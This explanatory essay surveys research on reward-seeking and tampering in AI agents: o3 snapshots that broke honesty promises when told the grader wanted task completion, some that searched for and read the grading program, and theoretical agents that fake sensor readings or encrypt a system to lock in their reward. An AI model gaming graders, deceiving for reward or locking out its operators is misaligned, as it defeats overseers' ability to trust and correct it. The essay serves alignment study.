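The clearest result came from a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. In a snapshot from early in training, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. In a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%.

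The late snapshot's rate was already close to 87% before the model read any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make the model honest once it believed that the grader wanted honesty. This happened even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. On the early snapshot, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent to the model, regardless of what the text said about the grader.

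This evidence bears on the assumption that a trained agent thinks about where its reward comes from, and it counts against a strong reading of Turner. The o3 snapshots came from ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks, and their beliefs about the grader changed their behavior. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5, whose internal states distinguished tasks that were easier to cheat on from harder ones. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it to score.

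Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. Their work therefore does not refute Turner's narrower claim that trained agents will not value reward for its own sake.

The experiment also leaves open whether these models would seek the signal itself, because it varied only what the grader was supposed to like and gave the model no chance to change the grader or its output. In the chess example, this corresponds to a player that loses on purpose when told that the judge admires losing. Such a player follows the judge against its builders' wishes but might never tamper with the sensor. The experiment therefore provides no evidence for the assumptions about the prior probability of the signal hypothesis and how much an agent would lose by testing it. Some o3 snapshots did search for the grading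 program and read it, which is a step toward the signal, though well short of rewriting the program.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published snapshots from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. This does little to undermine the o3 results, because it was a project for a training course and the two models differ in many ways. But it suggests that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is not enough by itself to produce reward-seeking. The amount of training or the capability of the model may matter.

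### Why training might favor it

Evolutionary biology has an equation for how a trait spreads, due to George Price. In its simplest form, for a trait that offspring inherit unchanged, the change in the trait's average level is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is reproductive success and w̄ is its average. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. Suppose that half of a model's answers show some trait, and that these earn 0.6 on average while the rest earn 0.4. If answers recur in proportion to their reward, the covariance is 0.05 and the average reward 0.5, so the trait's share rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. It makes no difference whether the trait caused the higher reward or merely went along with it.

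*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. Actions also had traits that were correlated with this quality but did not affect the reward. During training, positively correlated traits became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer.

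This supports both sides of the dispute between Cohen and Turner. Turner is right that reward can reinforce dispositions unrelated to seeking reward. But reward-seeking is itself a disposition, and if answers that come from thinking about the grader score slightly better than others, training will reinforce it even if no one intends that.

How much reward-seeking spreads may depend on how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking competes with skills that are each useful in only one kind of task. Suppose training has 1,000 updates. A specialized skill can benefit from about 100 of them if there are 10 kinds of task, but from only one if there are 1,000 kinds, while a habit of asking what the grader wants can benefit from all 1,000 updates. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate by the end if training is varied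 enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when its initial probability and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales.

One commenter on *Physics of RL* wrote that reward-seeking wins out if it transfers between tasks better than specialized skills can be learned. Another noted that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. General usefulness can therefore explain why reward-seeking might spread, but we can't use it to tell whether an agent is seeking reward.

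Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it against several real training setups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If so, enough variety in training could overcome a strong initial bias against reward-seeking, and that bias would give less protection than the third of Cohen's assumptions might suggest.

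Even then, training would not single out the reward signal as the agent's goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several related motivations that training could favor equally, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. The chess player might want the judge's approval, a high number from the sensor, or to be the version of itself that its developers keep. All three motives would produce the same games in training, but only the agent that wants the number has a direct reason to use the delusion box.

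## Utility functions over the whole interaction history

A designer who could write an agent's objective directly would not have to choose a reward signal. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents that aim to maximize expected reward, and that this aim does not match human goals. He described an alternative, the *observation-utility maximizer*, which has a fixed utility function U over its whole interaction history.

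Suppose the agent is in cycle k with history h and will act until cycle m. A reward maximizer takes the action a for which this sum is highest:

Σ P(h′ | ha) · (rₖ + … + rₘ)

An observation-utility maximizer takes the action for which this sum is highest:

Σ P(h′ | ha) · U(h′)

Both sums run over every complete history h′ of m cycles that begins with ha. P(h′ | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to h′, based on its beliefs and the choices it will make later. The rules differ only in the last factor. U can depend on anything in the history, including the agent's own actions.

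### Tampering that shows in the history

Dewey thought that an agent with a fixed U would not alter its sensors to report good news, provided that U was properly designed. Tampering leaves evidence in the interaction history, and a good U would give no credit for good news reported afterwards, because the sensors would no longer be reliable. The agent would therefore have no reason to tamper with them.

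Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a fixed utility function but still uses the delusion box, because its utility depends only on its observations. The evidence of tampering is in its actions, which include the program it sends to the box. This example therefore doesn't show that an agent with a utility function over the whole interaction history would do the same.

A three-cycle game illustrates the difference. In each cycle the agent makes a move and sends a program to the box. It normally observes "in play" twice and then the judge's verdict. It has a 60% chance of winning, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. In the third cycle the agent can program the box to report "win" whatever the judge decides. It still makes its third move, so its real chance of winning stays at 60%.

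| Program in the third cycle | Observations | Utility from observations alone | Utility from the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave reports unchanged | in play, in play, win | 1 | 1 |
| Leave reports unchanged | in play, in play, loss | 0 | 0 |
| Always report "win" | in play, in play, win | 1 | 0.6 |

An honest win and a faked win produce the same observations, so any function of observations alone gives them the same utility. The goal-seeker expects 0.6 from honest play and a certain 1 from tampering, so it tampers. A function of the whole history can exclude the faked report and base utility on the rest of the history, which indicates a 60% chance of a win. Tampering is then worth 0.6, the same as honest play (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0).

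Discounting the faked report therefore removes the agent's incentive to tamper with its sensor, but doesn't give it a reason to leave the sensor alone. The agent has such a reason when it needs its observations to act well. Suppose it programs the box one cycle earlier, cannot see its opponent's reply, and so has only a 40% chance of winning. The whole history is then worth 0.4, and the agent prefers to keep its sensor working. A designer who wants the agent to prefer not tampering in every case could subtract a penalty for any action that touches the sensor, but the penalty would also discourage the agent from repairing a broken one.

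### What "properly designed" has to cover

To discount a faked report, U has to contain an account of how histories relate to the world. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, give a formula for the ideal version. Let v be the designer's true utility function, which applies to the states that the world passes through, s. The matching utility of a history is

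U(h) = E[v(s) | h]

This is the average of v over the ways the world might have gone, given the history. The 0.6 in the last row of the table is one such average. Everitt and Hutter take the average using the true environment, which no designer knows, so a real designer would have to use a model of it instead.

The designer would also need v. Everitt and Hutter doubt that anyone could specify it fully, because people do not completely know their own preferences and could not write all the ones they do know into a computer program.

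Specifying the model of the world is difficult even for a goal as simple as winning at chess. The same arm movement might clean a camera lens in one room and cover it in another, so a list of forbidden movements is not enough. Suppose there are 100 ways to fake a win, and U has an independent 99% chance of detecting each one. The chance that it detects them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it misses one, that fake is worth 1 to the agent while honest play is worth 0.6, so a capable planner will look for such exceptions.

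The agent's model of the world improves as it learns, but U stays fixed. The agent may learn that an action will confuse the judge, while U, written years earlier, still counts the judge's verdict as good evidence. The action is in the history, but U does not connect it with the verdict. Dewey's argument therefore shows that some utility functions over histories give no incentive to fake observations. Finding one is most of the difficulty, and calling a utility function "properly designed" presupposes that this has been done.

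Everitt and Hutter also prove a bound on how much an error in U can hurt the designer. They define misalignment as the expected absolute difference between the agent's utility and the designer's over the histories the agent produces. The designer's expected utility is at least the agent's expected utility minus the misalignment. For example, if U fails to exclude a way of faking a win, the agent may expect a utility of 1 from a history worth only 0.6 to the designer. The misalignment is then 0.4, and the bound is exactly 0.6. (Everitt and Hutter first rescale both functions to a common range, but the inequality holds without this step.) Better planning raises the agent's expected utility, but when the gain comes from an unrecognized fake, the misalignment rises by the same amount.

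### Any agent can be written as a utility maximizer

In a draft of his paper, Dewey gave a construction that turns any agent into an observation-utility maximizer. Let A be the agent's rule, so that A(h) is the action it takes after history h. Define U as follows:

- U(h′) = 1 if every action in h′ is the one that A would have taken at that point.
- U(h′) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that maximizes this U does what A does in every cycle. The construction works for a thermostat, a chess player that always resigns, and a reward maximizer that tampers with its sensor.

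Dewey concluded that observation-utility maximizers have no characteristic behavior. He had argued that reward maximizers take control of their reward, but he could not prove anything similar about observation-utility maximizers because every possible agent is one. For the same reason, the claim that an agent maximizes some utility function over its history rules out no behavior, so no experiment could show it to be false.

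The constructed U also explains nothing. For a thermostat that turns on the heating below 20 degrees, U gives 1 to every history in which the thermostat has followed this rule, even if someone has left the window open and the room is freezing. An agent that cared about the temperature would close the window if it could, but one that maximizes U would not. One must already know the rule A to write U down, so U predicts nothing that A does not. A utility function is informative about an agent only if someone limits in advance what it may depend on, for instance to facts about the room.

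### Whether a reward signal can express every goal

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a number the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which goals the hypothesis covers.

They treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories, since an agent can usually choose only how likely each history is. The ranking must meet four conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had used to justify expected utility:

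- **Completeness.** For any two distributions, the ranking puts one above the other or counts them as equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble between A and C is at least as good as the same gamble between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

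A ranking that meets these conditions orders distributions by the expected value of some utility function u over histories. It is then easy to turn u into rewards. Let t be the latest *transition*, meaning one observation and one action. The reward for t is the change in utility that it causes:

r = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If the utility of a growing history goes from 0 to 0.6, then 0.5, then 1, the rewards are 0.6, −0.1 and 0.5, which add up to the final utility of 1.

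The negative reward is essential. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a marathon runner who wants to beat the previous day's time. If improvements earn reward but setbacks carry no penalty, the runner's best plan is to slow down and speed up again forever. To prevent this, the penalty for getting slower must be as large as the reward for getting faster.

This reward depends on the whole history, so the agent may need to remember everything to compute it. Engineers usually prefer a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest transition and allows much more efficient planning. For a Markov reward to exist, Bowling and colleagues prove, the ranking must also meet a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. For each transition t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

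u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

In other words, putting t in front of two futures shrinks the difference in their utility by a factor that depends only on t. The five conditions are necessary and sufficient for u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h), which gives the usual sum of discounted rewards.

A utility function that discounts reports after tampering fails the fifth condition. Suppose t is an action that scrambles the sensor, so it reports wins and losses at random from then on. A reported win is normally worth more than a reported loss, but after t they are worth the same, so γ(t) must be 0. Strong moves are still worth more than blunders after t, because they still affect who wins, so γ(t) must be greater than 0. No number satisfies both requirements, so no reward computed from the agent's latest observation and action can express this goal.

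The problem disappears if each observation includes a record of whether the sensor has been scrambled, because the reward can then depend on the record. Bowling and colleagues point to similar additions for other goals that fail the fifth condition. But the agent might falsify the record too.

A utility function over interaction histories cannot express goals about situations that never arise. Two chess players that produce the same histories receive the same utility, even if one would cheat when left unsupervised but never gets the chance.

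Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, accept the theorem but question its conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, one is preferred or both are equally good, but some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice cannot be compared at all. Independence excludes goals that are sensitive to risk. Abel and colleagues would keep using rewards, but they want designers to know what they are assuming when they write a reward function and to consider other ways of describing goals.

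Independence rules out some ordinary preferences, such as those that limit risk. Suppose a self-driving taxi should make as many trips as possible with at most a 1% chance of an accident. Plan A gives 10 trips and no risk, and plan B gives 20 trips and a 2% risk. B breaks the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the taxi carries out its plan or stays in the garage. Plan A then gives 5 expected trips and no risk, and plan B gives 10 expected trips and a 1% risk. B is now within the limit and therefore better, a reversal that independence forbids.

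These objections apply equally to observation-utility maximizers and reward maximizers, because both rank their options by the expected value of a number. The two differ only in the fifth condition.

Dewey's construction can represent every agent, yet some goals cannot be expressed by any utility function. These results are compatible because the construction reproduces only what the taxi does, while the theorem of Bowling and colleagues concerns the taxi's whole ranking, including choices it may never face. Once the taxi has settled on a policy, one can write a U that rewards it for following that policy, but this U would not reproduce its preferences among plan A, plan B and the two coin flips.

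### What the agent predicts when it plans

In response to Dewey's draft, Hibbard objected that an observation-utility maximizer can also be translated into a reward maximizer. If the reward is defined as 0 until the last cycle and then as the utility of the history, an agent that maximizes it would behave exactly like the observation-utility maximizer. Dewey replied that a reward maximizer receives its rewards from the environment as part of its observations, so one cannot simply define them with a formula.

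The same utility function over interaction histories can lead to different behavior depending on whether the agent or a separate device computes it. If the agent computes it from the histories it predicts, calling the result a reward changes nothing. If a separate device computes it and sends the agent the result, the agent predicts the device's output, which the agent can raise by interfering with the device.

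Everitt and Hutter distinguish simulating evaluations from evaluating simulations. In their example, a program administers a computer system, and its reward function measures the system's performance and integrity. The program discovers a variable in memory that tracks its reward. It raises the variable far above its normal range and encrypts the system with its own key so that nobody can lower it. A reward maximizer, which simulates evaluations, would rate this plan highly because it predicts high rewards. An administrator that evaluates simulations would apply its current reward function to the predicted future and give a low score to an encrypted system that no one else could use.

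In general, any history with the maximum reward in every cycle is optimal for a reward maximizer, however those rewards came about. For an agent that evaluates simulations, such a history is optimal only if the agent's current reward function also gives it the maximum reward in every cycle. This agent needs an explicit world model that keeps predictions separate from their evaluation. Everitt and Hutter did not know how to build the same property into an agent that learns the value of actions directly, without such a model.

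Evaluating simulations does not protect the observations. If the administrator could feed itself fake performance data, the predicted history would contain excellent data and its current function would score that history highly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats reward-function tampering and input tampering as separate problems, and lists Dewey's paper among the sources of the method that deals with reward-function tampering. The form of an observation-utility maximizer's choice rule protects it against reward-function tampering whatever U is, but its protection against input tampering depends entirely on what the designer has put into U.

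### Which utility functions have a best policy

Dewey's agent stops at cycle m. With finitely many actions and observations, it has only finitely many policies, so one of them must be best. An agent with no last cycle may have no best policy, as Wyeth and Hutter show with an example. The agent can press a button once. Pressing it in cycle t is worth 1 − 1/t, with no discount for delay, and never pressing it is worth 0. Whatever cycle the agent chooses, the next one is better. An agent that decided in every cycle whether to wait would therefore always wait and get 0, the worst possible outcome.

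Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be *continuous*. This means that for any infinite history, the best and worst utilities among the histories that share its first n cycles must both approach its own utility as n grows. So for any margin of error, there is a point after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than that margin. The button example violates this condition because the history in which the agent never presses the button has utility 0, but however long the agent has waited, it can still get nearly 1 by pressing later.

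Discounting restores continuity. If each cycle of delay multiplies the payment by 0.9, pressing in cycle t is worth 0.9^t × (1 − 1/t), which is about 0.486 in cycle 3, 0.492 in cycle 4 and 0.472 in cycle 5, so the agent presses in cycle 4. Without a discount, the agent could instead get within 0.01 of the unreachable maximum by committing to press in cycle 100.

A continuous utility function guarantees that a best policy exists, but some discontinuous utility functions have a best policy too. For example, an agent's utility might be 1 if a machine never breaks down and 0 if it does. This function is discontinuous because a breakdown at any time, however late, takes the utility from 1 to 0. The agent can still have an obvious best policy, such as servicing the machine every day.

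For every continuous utility function, Wyeth and Hutter define a version of AIXI that maximizes the function's expected value under AIXI's usual beliefs and does not need rewards. They were partly responding to the argument that AIXI's drive to maximize reward would lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. They say that, for AI safety, one may want a utility function that the user can specify separately from the rest of the agent. They prove that such an agent is well defined, but leave the choice of function to the user.

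Unlike Dewey's version, the extension also requires choosing how to value histories that break off, because some programs in AIXI's prior stop producing observations. One reading is that the agent has died and gets nothing more. Another is that the program has failed to make a prediction, so the agent does not know what comes next and assumes the worst continuation.

Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which the two readings give different values. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the observations stop. The reward in cycle t has weight 2^(−t). If stopping means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 and always taking action 1 is worth 1, so the agent prefers action 1. If stopping means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per cycle, the environment's lowest reward. Always taking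 action 2 is then worth 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2.

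## Utility functions over the states of a learned world model

The utility function of Dewey's agent contains an account of how histories relate to the world that stays fixed as the agent learns. Hibbard's world-state utility agent instead derives this account from the world model it learns. The designer specifies what matters, for example that a man called John Smith is healthy, and the agent works out from its model how likely that is.

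Hibbard arrived at the idea by thinking about his dogs. He could neither see nor hear them, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged from his mental picture of it that they were reasonably happy. A fake video of happy dogs would not have served his purpose, because it would have made his picture less accurate without changing the dogs themselves.

### From a history to a utility

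The agent begins by choosing the single model that best explains its history h:

q₀ = the model q with the highest P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here ρ(q) is the prior weight of model q, and P(h | q) is the probability that q would have produced the observations in h in response to the actions in h. AIXI keeps a mixture of deterministic programs, whereas Hibbard's agent uses one program that can make random choices. Suppose the agent has seen 1, 0, 1. A model that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the coin model is one bit shorter, its prior weight is twice as large, so the agent adopts the coin model until it has more evidence.

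The agent then averages utility over everything that might be going on inside the model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u₀(h, z)

Each z is one possible history of the model's hidden states, and u₀(z) is its utility. If u₀ is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and the model gives a 70% probability that he is healthy, then u(h) is 0.7. The agent plans with this u by expectimax, as before.

The ideal utility function over histories, U(h) = E[v(s) | h], has the same form but uses the true environment instead of the learned model. Hibbard's version is still a function of the interaction history, and Wyeth and Hutter say their general class of utility functions covers it, along with other earlier proposals.

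### Guessing a hidden variable

Hibbard's first example is a world with three hidden variables, s, r and v, each of which is true or false. They change in every step:

- s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true in the previous step, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value.
- r takes the previous value of s.
- v takes the previous value of r.

The agent normally sees s and v but never r. It has a delusion box that lets it overwrite both observations with any values it chooses. It also guesses true or false at every step. Its actions don't affect the three variables.

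In Hibbard's example, the designer writes the utility function before the agent knows anything about its environment. The agent gets 1 when its guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise, so it must first discover that such a variable exists. During a training period, a different utility function makes it learn a model, and it finds that its observations usually repeat every seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they cannot track a seven-step cycle. If the agent fakes its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the step it would have reached anyway, so something the agent cannot see must have tracked it. Hibbard's program checked 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. The description in the utility function then matches r, the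 unobserved variable.

After training, the utility of each step is the probability that the guess is right. An agent that watches is always right, because r is the previous value of s, which it has already seen. (Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, puts its accuracy at 0.99, but under his rules the random flip happens before the agent sees s, so it should be 1.) An agent that fakes its observations has to calculate s from older ones, and the result may be wrong if it missed a flip. Even one step of faking lowers the chance of a right guess in the next step to 0.99. The agent's model therefore predicts a lower utility if it uses the box, so the agent doesn't use it.

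Hibbard does not calculate how quickly the guesses get worse, but it follows from his rules. Each value of s depends on its values two and three steps earlier. A flip therefore changes s immediately and again two, three and four steps later, and this pattern repeats every seven steps. For every seven steps the agent is blind, a flip at any of four would change the value it needs. The guess is right if an even number of these flips occurred. For n possible flips, each with probability 0.01, the chance of an even number is (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2.

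| Blind steps | Possible flips that matter | Chance of a right guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.72 |
| 350 | 200 | 0.51 |

After 70 blind steps, the chance is (1 + 0.98^40)/2, or about 0.72. After 350 steps, the agent might as well toss a coin.

An agent whose utility depended only on its observations would behave differently in the same world. If its utility were 1 whenever its first observation was true, it would average about 0.5 per step by watching, since s is true about half the time in the long run, and 1 per step by faking. Hibbard's result is compatible with Ring and Orseau's because his utility function, like Dewey's, also depends on the agent's actions.

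### Why the agent keeps watching

In Hibbard's other example, the agent must predict a variable it can see. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. An agent that knows the current value can predict the next one with certainty three times out of four and is right half the time otherwise, for an average accuracy of 0.875. If it keeps the box switched on, its average accuracy falls to 0.5.

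Hibbard concludes from these cases that an agent with this kind of utility function needs honest observations, because it has to estimate the state of the world accurately. He acknowledges that his examples don't prove this for any broad class of agents.

The lesson is too general, because accurate estimates are useful to the agent only if they can change what it does. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if John Smith is healthy and 0 if he is ill, and it is 70% sure that he is healthy but can do nothing for him. If it looks, it will find him healthy with probability 0.7, so its expected utility is 0.7. If it shows itself a fake picture of a healthy man, the picture does not change its estimate, and its expected utility is still 0.7, so it has no reason to prefer looking. In Hibbard's examples the agent's utility depends on a new guess in every step, so better information always leads to a better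 choice.

The world must also remain partly unpredictable to the agent. If s never flipped, an agent that had learned the rules could guess r correctly forever without looking, and it would be indifferent to the box. Hibbard replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can learn to predict it perfectly. This reply works only if the randomness affects what the agent cares about. For example, an agent that cared only about the dates of the next century's eclipses could already calculate them accurately, so it would gain little from further observation.

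### Utility functions that favor delusion

The agent's refusal to use the box also depends on which part of the world its utility function is about. Everitt and Hutter divide the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion function d, which turns the true reward into the reward that the agent observes. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, the value of an action a is

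V(a) = Σ P(inner state | a) · u(inner state)

The delusion function has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by changing it.

However, the agent's sensor is part of the world too, and a designer could write a utility function that depends on it:

u(s) = d(true reward in state s)

This function of the world's state returns the sensor's reading, so an agent that maximizes it will fix the sensor at 1. Everitt and Hutter conclude that basing utility on states does not guarantee protection against wireheading. Hibbard told them that his model-based functions differ in spirit from their functions of the inner state, but they thought a similar argument applied to both. The danger does seem to carry over to Hibbard's functions, since a description such as "the score on the display" would match the display in the agent's model.

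A designer may not be able to separate the sensor perfectly from the rest of the world, but Everitt and Hutter show that this matters little if the error is small. If changing the delusion function alone never changes the utility by more than 0.05, the agent can gain at most 0.05 by doing so. The chess player would lose on the clock if it tampered, which would lower its expected utility from 0.2 to at most −0.95, so it keeps playing.

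Everitt and Hutter also suggest how to build such utility functions. The designer divides the agent's representation of the world into many small pieces, scores each piece by the same rule and adds up the scores. A sensor takes up only a few pieces, so faking its output changes the total very little. The method assumes that the representation is laid out roughly like the real world and that the designer cares about every part of the world about equally. They left the plausibility of these assumptions to later research.

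### The experience machine

Everitt and Hutter expect a reward maximizer to accept the pleasant delusions of Nozick's experience machine and a world-state utility agent to refuse them. A person might refuse the machine because of what would happen to their friends and work, however pleasant life inside would feel. A world-state utility agent that cares about the chessboard judges the offer in the same way. It applies its utility function to the outcome its model predicts, in which the game is lost but the sensor reports a win.

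The comparison does not hold for every agent with a utility function over real-world states. Such an agent would still enter the machine if it cared about the sensor's output.

The reasons for refusing can also differ. If the machine harmed nothing outside it, a person who values contact with reality for its own sake would still refuse, but a world-state utility agent with nothing left to decide would be indifferent. The agent would also not be deluded inside the machine, because its history would include switching the machine on, and it would discount everything that followed. Hibbard similarly remarks that when he watches a movie, he updates his model of make-believe worlds but not his model of the real one.

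In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) also compares his agents to people who avoid drugs. He says he does not become a meth addict because his model of the world predicts that he would then stop caring about his health and his wife. This is weak evidence for his agent design, since people who do become addicts have models of the world too.

### Matching a description to the model

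Before the agent can protect something it cares about, it has to find that thing in its model. In chess, the designer knows the whole environment and can write the utility function directly in terms of the board. In the physical world, the designer knows only some of what the agent will find. Hibbard suggests that the designer describe a person, such as John Smith, by his name, address and photographs and leave the agent to match the description to something in its model. This approach is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment. Hibbard adds that a reward signal does not avoid the problem, because a designer who relies on one assumes that something in the environment accurately signals what the agent should do.

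The match can fail. If the world in the first example had no unobserved variable, or had two, the agent would either fail or keep learning in case a match turned up. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for matching descriptions exist and does not discuss how they would work.

The agent's model may also be wrong. No known algorithm finds the best model, so a real agent would have to settle for a good one. If the random flips of s happened to match the agent's guesses by chance, it might conclude that its guesses cause the flips. Hibbard gives the example of someone who shoots himself after mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. He treats such errors as a separate and simpler problem than wireheading.

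This understates the problem, because a powerful agent has an incentive to find and exploit the weak parts of its model, as *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) points out. A plan can look excellent simply because the model is wrong about it. The recommended remedy is to reduce an action's predicted utility when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose the model predicts a utility of 0.95 for an untried plan and 0.7 for a familiar one. If the agent subtracts 0.4 from the first and 0.1 from the second for uncertainty, it chooses the familiar plan, by 0.6 to 0.55. The remedy works only if the agent knows where its model is unreliable.

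### When the agent replaces its model

Even a successful match may not last, because the agent can replace its model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies what then happens to the utility function. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states that its model contains. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms as such, its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

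A reward maximizer avoids the crisis because its set of possible observations stays the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this solution because a reward is only a proxy for the changes designers want in the world, and the agent may manipulate the reward.

His own method translates the old utility function into the new model. A map φ assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

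De Blanc looks for φ together with a map ψ in the opposite direction, and asks how well each model can simulate the other. One can predict the result of a move in the new model by translating the current state into the old model with φ, making the move there, and translating the result back with ψ. The maps are good if this prediction is close to the new model's own. The same test applies in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. A program adjusts φ and ψ to minimize the total mismatch.

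De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The program reached different answers from different starting points, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model |
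|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 1/2 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as it should. But if the agent's goal had been to stand in the second place, the new middle place would have a utility of about 0.5, and it is unclear whether the designer would want this.

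De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation when the models are large, and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. It also compares only how the two models behave, so it cannot take into account why the designer valued a particular state.

LessWrong's page on *ontology identification* illustrates the problem using an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. This goal was chosen because diamond seems clearly defined as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. Suppose the agent considers only worlds made of classical atoms, and its utility function counts such carbon atoms. When the agent sees evidence of nuclear physics, we would want it to decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons. But none of its hypotheses include nuclei. The simplest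 remaining explanation is a classical world containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the world outside this imaginary computer.

According to *ontology identification*, nobody has even a candidate formula for making the sensible choice. De Blanc's method is arguably a candidate, but only for models about as small as the corridor. The choice can also depend on values. For example, carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds, and the original definition of diamond does not settle whether it counts.

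One suggestion in *ontology identification* is to restrict the agent to models that represent causes explicitly, so that its utility function can refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Hibbard's agent already does this by using *dynamic Bayesian networks*, in which variables influence one another from one step to the next. However, the best network might simulate another program, and its representation of diamonds would then be hidden inside that program.

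Some concepts are more likely than others to survive a change of model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two conditions under which a hidden variable in one model must be a function of the hidden variables in another. The variable must explain all the dependence between separate observations, and each observation alone must determine it. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Widely separated portions of the gas are independent once the temperature is known, and any one portion reveals the temperature. An agent whose goal is a certain temperature may therefore be able to keep that goal when its model changes, because any new model that explains the dependence between the portions must also determine the temperature, at least approximately.

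The theorem assumes that both models make the same predictions about these observations, although they may disagree about others. But an agent often changes its model because the old one made wrong predictions. In the corridor, for example, the old model predicts that it takes three moves to get from the left end to the right, and the new model predicts four. The theorem is therefore more useful to an agent that finds a better way to represent what it already predicts correctly than to one that discovers it was wrong. Also, a variable that meets both conditions does not always exist.

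### Remedies for input tampering

Everitt and colleagues treat Hibbard's proposal as one of two remedies for input tampering. An agent's observations depend on the state of the world, and this relationship may vary within limits. For example, the camera's view may change when the agent turns its head. The agent tampers with its input when it pushes the relationship outside the range its designers intended. In Everitt and colleagues' example, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can tamper by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens and then looking at the goal area.

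The agent has a stronger incentive to tamper if the reward function has its own camera, because the agent can fool that camera and still see clearly through a different one.

One remedy is a reward function over the whole history, like the one in Dewey's construction, which rewards the agent only as long as it follows a chosen policy. In the diamond example, the agent would get its reward only for taking one step up and one step right and then stopping. Everitt and colleagues accept that this is impractical, because a designer who knew the right policy could usually program it directly.

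Hibbard's remedy is to define the reward function on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on its observations. The agent derives these beliefs from its history, so they cannot contain more information than the history does, and a function of the whole history could express the same goals. But the beliefs are a convenient summary that contains everything the agent uses to plan.

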